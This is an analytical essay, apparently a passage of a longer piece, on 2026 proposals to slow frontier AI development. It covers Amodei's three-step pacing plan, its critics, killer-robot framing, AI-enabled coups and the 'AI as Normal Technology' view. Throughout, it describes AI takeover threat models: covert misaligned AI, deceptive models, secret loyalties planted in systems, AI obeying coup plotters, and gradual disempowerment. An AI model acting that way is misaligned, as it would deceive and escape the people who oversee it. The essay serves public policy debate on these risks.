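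The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. A government could change this by holding every company to the same rule and checking compliance.

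Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore good evidence of worry among senior people but weaker evidence of what most employees think.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter played down the danger. The letter opens by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%. If engineers disagreed this much about a bridge's safety, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and a joint statement that began by promising better commutes would look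 bad. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", which readers might take to mean recent hacking incidents, while some signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but considers this a strength, because people who disagree about extinction could all sign.

That ambiguity weakens the letter, which sets no level of danger at which anyone would have to slow down and places no duty on the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, which helps explain these omissions. Still, a government can't negotiate limits at short notice if nobody knows how to verify them, so the request is reasonable even for people who think a slowdown may never be needed.

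### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further and argued that companies should slow down now. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while training and research continue. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
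2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first proposed one. Models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people much, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he believes another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

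In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported at the end of November that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. He also proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic would begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days. It is also delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

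In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that if people will lose control after six more generations of models, the waits will add only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop.

On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two he says would make a real difference. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Häggström's criticism is therefore much stronger against what Anthropic has promised than against what Amodei wants governments to require.

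Other critics worry that the plan would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for a job there, and that one whom the industry pays well will depend on its money. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, an energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

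Karpf overstates the case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei has asked governments to require evaluators. But a legal requirement alone wouldn't settle who hires and pays the evaluators or whether they can stop a release, and it would change little if it left those decisions to the companies.

The second step is a problem under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing on how fast to improve their products. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls this "a cartel with a chaplain". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up.

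Whether it would do so depends on the design. A speed limit that applied only to the most capable models would help smaller companies close the gap. Rules that required every developer to pay for audits and lawyers could widen it because, as Trent says, a training run that costs $100 million is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by setting the limits themselves, in public, so that the companies did not have to negotiate with one another. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead urged the companies to set up "a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, according to the New York State Assembly (2026).

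In the third step, Amodei wants a safety agreement with China but would keep restricting its access to advanced chips, because he thinks it would be dangerous for an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations. Such a body would be fairer to countries that build no AI but face its dangers, but it would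 probably take years to create, and Amodei expects the dangers his plan addresses within months.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause. But he disputes the more basic assumption that careful work can make the risks very small. If he is right, extra time won't help unless researchers also find better methods.

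The plan is mainly a defence against misaligned AI, whether it acts secretly or openly. It limits how quickly companies develop more capable models but not how quickly banks, armies and ministries adopt the existing ones. Gradual disempowerment could therefore continue throughout the slowdown.

### Does the killer-robot image mislead people?

Support for any of these measures depends partly on what people imagine when they hear about AI danger, and many imagine armed robots. Critics of this image say it leads people to look for the wrong signs. An AI could rewrite a ministry's forecasts without having a body or hating anyone. Someone watching for robots in the street might see no danger in a helpful program that people depend on too much to remove.

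Alarming stories can also make warnings less credible. Sharp thinks AI leaders are projecting their own fears onto a public that is too busy to check them. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI considered GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. Each time a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, people have more reason to ignore the next warning, even if the next model really is dangerous.

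But a calm description can hide how much is at stake. Soares complained that phrases such as "strengthen oversight" in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter make the danger sound like something ordinary regulation can handle. His fears include robots in automated factories that build more factories until they crush humanity. *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?* (Feffer, 2026) begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against robots harming people, then points out that armed forces have already used AI to help choose targets in the Iran war.

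Some AI takeovers might end with killer robots, but most would not begin with them. The image of a killer robot could therefore help persuade people that the danger is serious while leading them to support the wrong precautions. They might think a ban on armed drones would deal with the whole problem, and might find a company's decision to let its AI write the security rules for other AI too dull to question. Campaigners could reduce this risk by describing the early steps of a takeover as vividly as the last one.

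### People who use AI to seize power

Some researchers worry about human power-seekers rather than AI ones. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could let a small group take over a country. Coup leaders have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. AI could do their work and might not refuse orders.

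Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could become possible. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design and hacking.

This danger doesn't depend on misalignment or on AI developing aims of its own, because people who want to rule others already exist. Feffer makes a similar argument, with Donald Trump as his example of someone who has already done what people fear from AI. Readers can reject his view of Trump and still accept that human ambition is easier to explain than ambition in a machine.

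Some measures against AI takeover would also help prevent coups. Outside evaluators could look for secret loyalties in AI systems, and securing model weights would stop a plotter from stealing a model. Other measures could make a coup easier. An AI that obeyed its user perfectly would obey a plotter, and a slowdown that left two or three companies in charge of the best models would give their leaders and governments more power. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and want several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems.

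A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have removed most of the obstacles in its way. So people who rank coups first and people who rank covert takeover first should agree on a good deal, including that no single person or system should command a country's automated forces.

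### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into risks other than catastrophic misalignment, which they call by far the most speculative risk they consider. The others they discuss are accidents, competition that makes companies careless, misuse, and harm to society as a whole. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that more evidence could show whether it is. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question.

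"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the ordinary process of adopting technology will catch most dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The paper treats deception as an important engineering problem, and argues that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals.

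Companies that neglect safety can also lose business. Waymo, which was cautious with its self-driving cars, has outlasted Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media is a less encouraging case, because it is much harder to prove that a news feed caused a particular harm. Harm from a covert takeover would also be harder to trace to its cause than harm from a car crash.

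They also think it is too early to plan for superintelligence. In their essay, as quoted by Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they compare this to preparing for electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

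The Hugging Face attack exposes a gap in the argument about gradual adoption. Most of the agents ran on a model that no customer had used, and customers who adopt AI slowly and carefully can't prevent harm that a system causes before its developer releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis, so their reassurance doesn't cover one of the main routes to open conflict.

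Even so, their priorities make sense for much of government spending. Fraud, cyberattacks and careless use of AI are already hurting people, and more secure computer networks and better screening for biological weapons would help whether or not any AI seeks power. Their definition of a speculative risk also supports studying misalignment, since astronomers had to keep measuring the asteroid's path to learn that it would miss.
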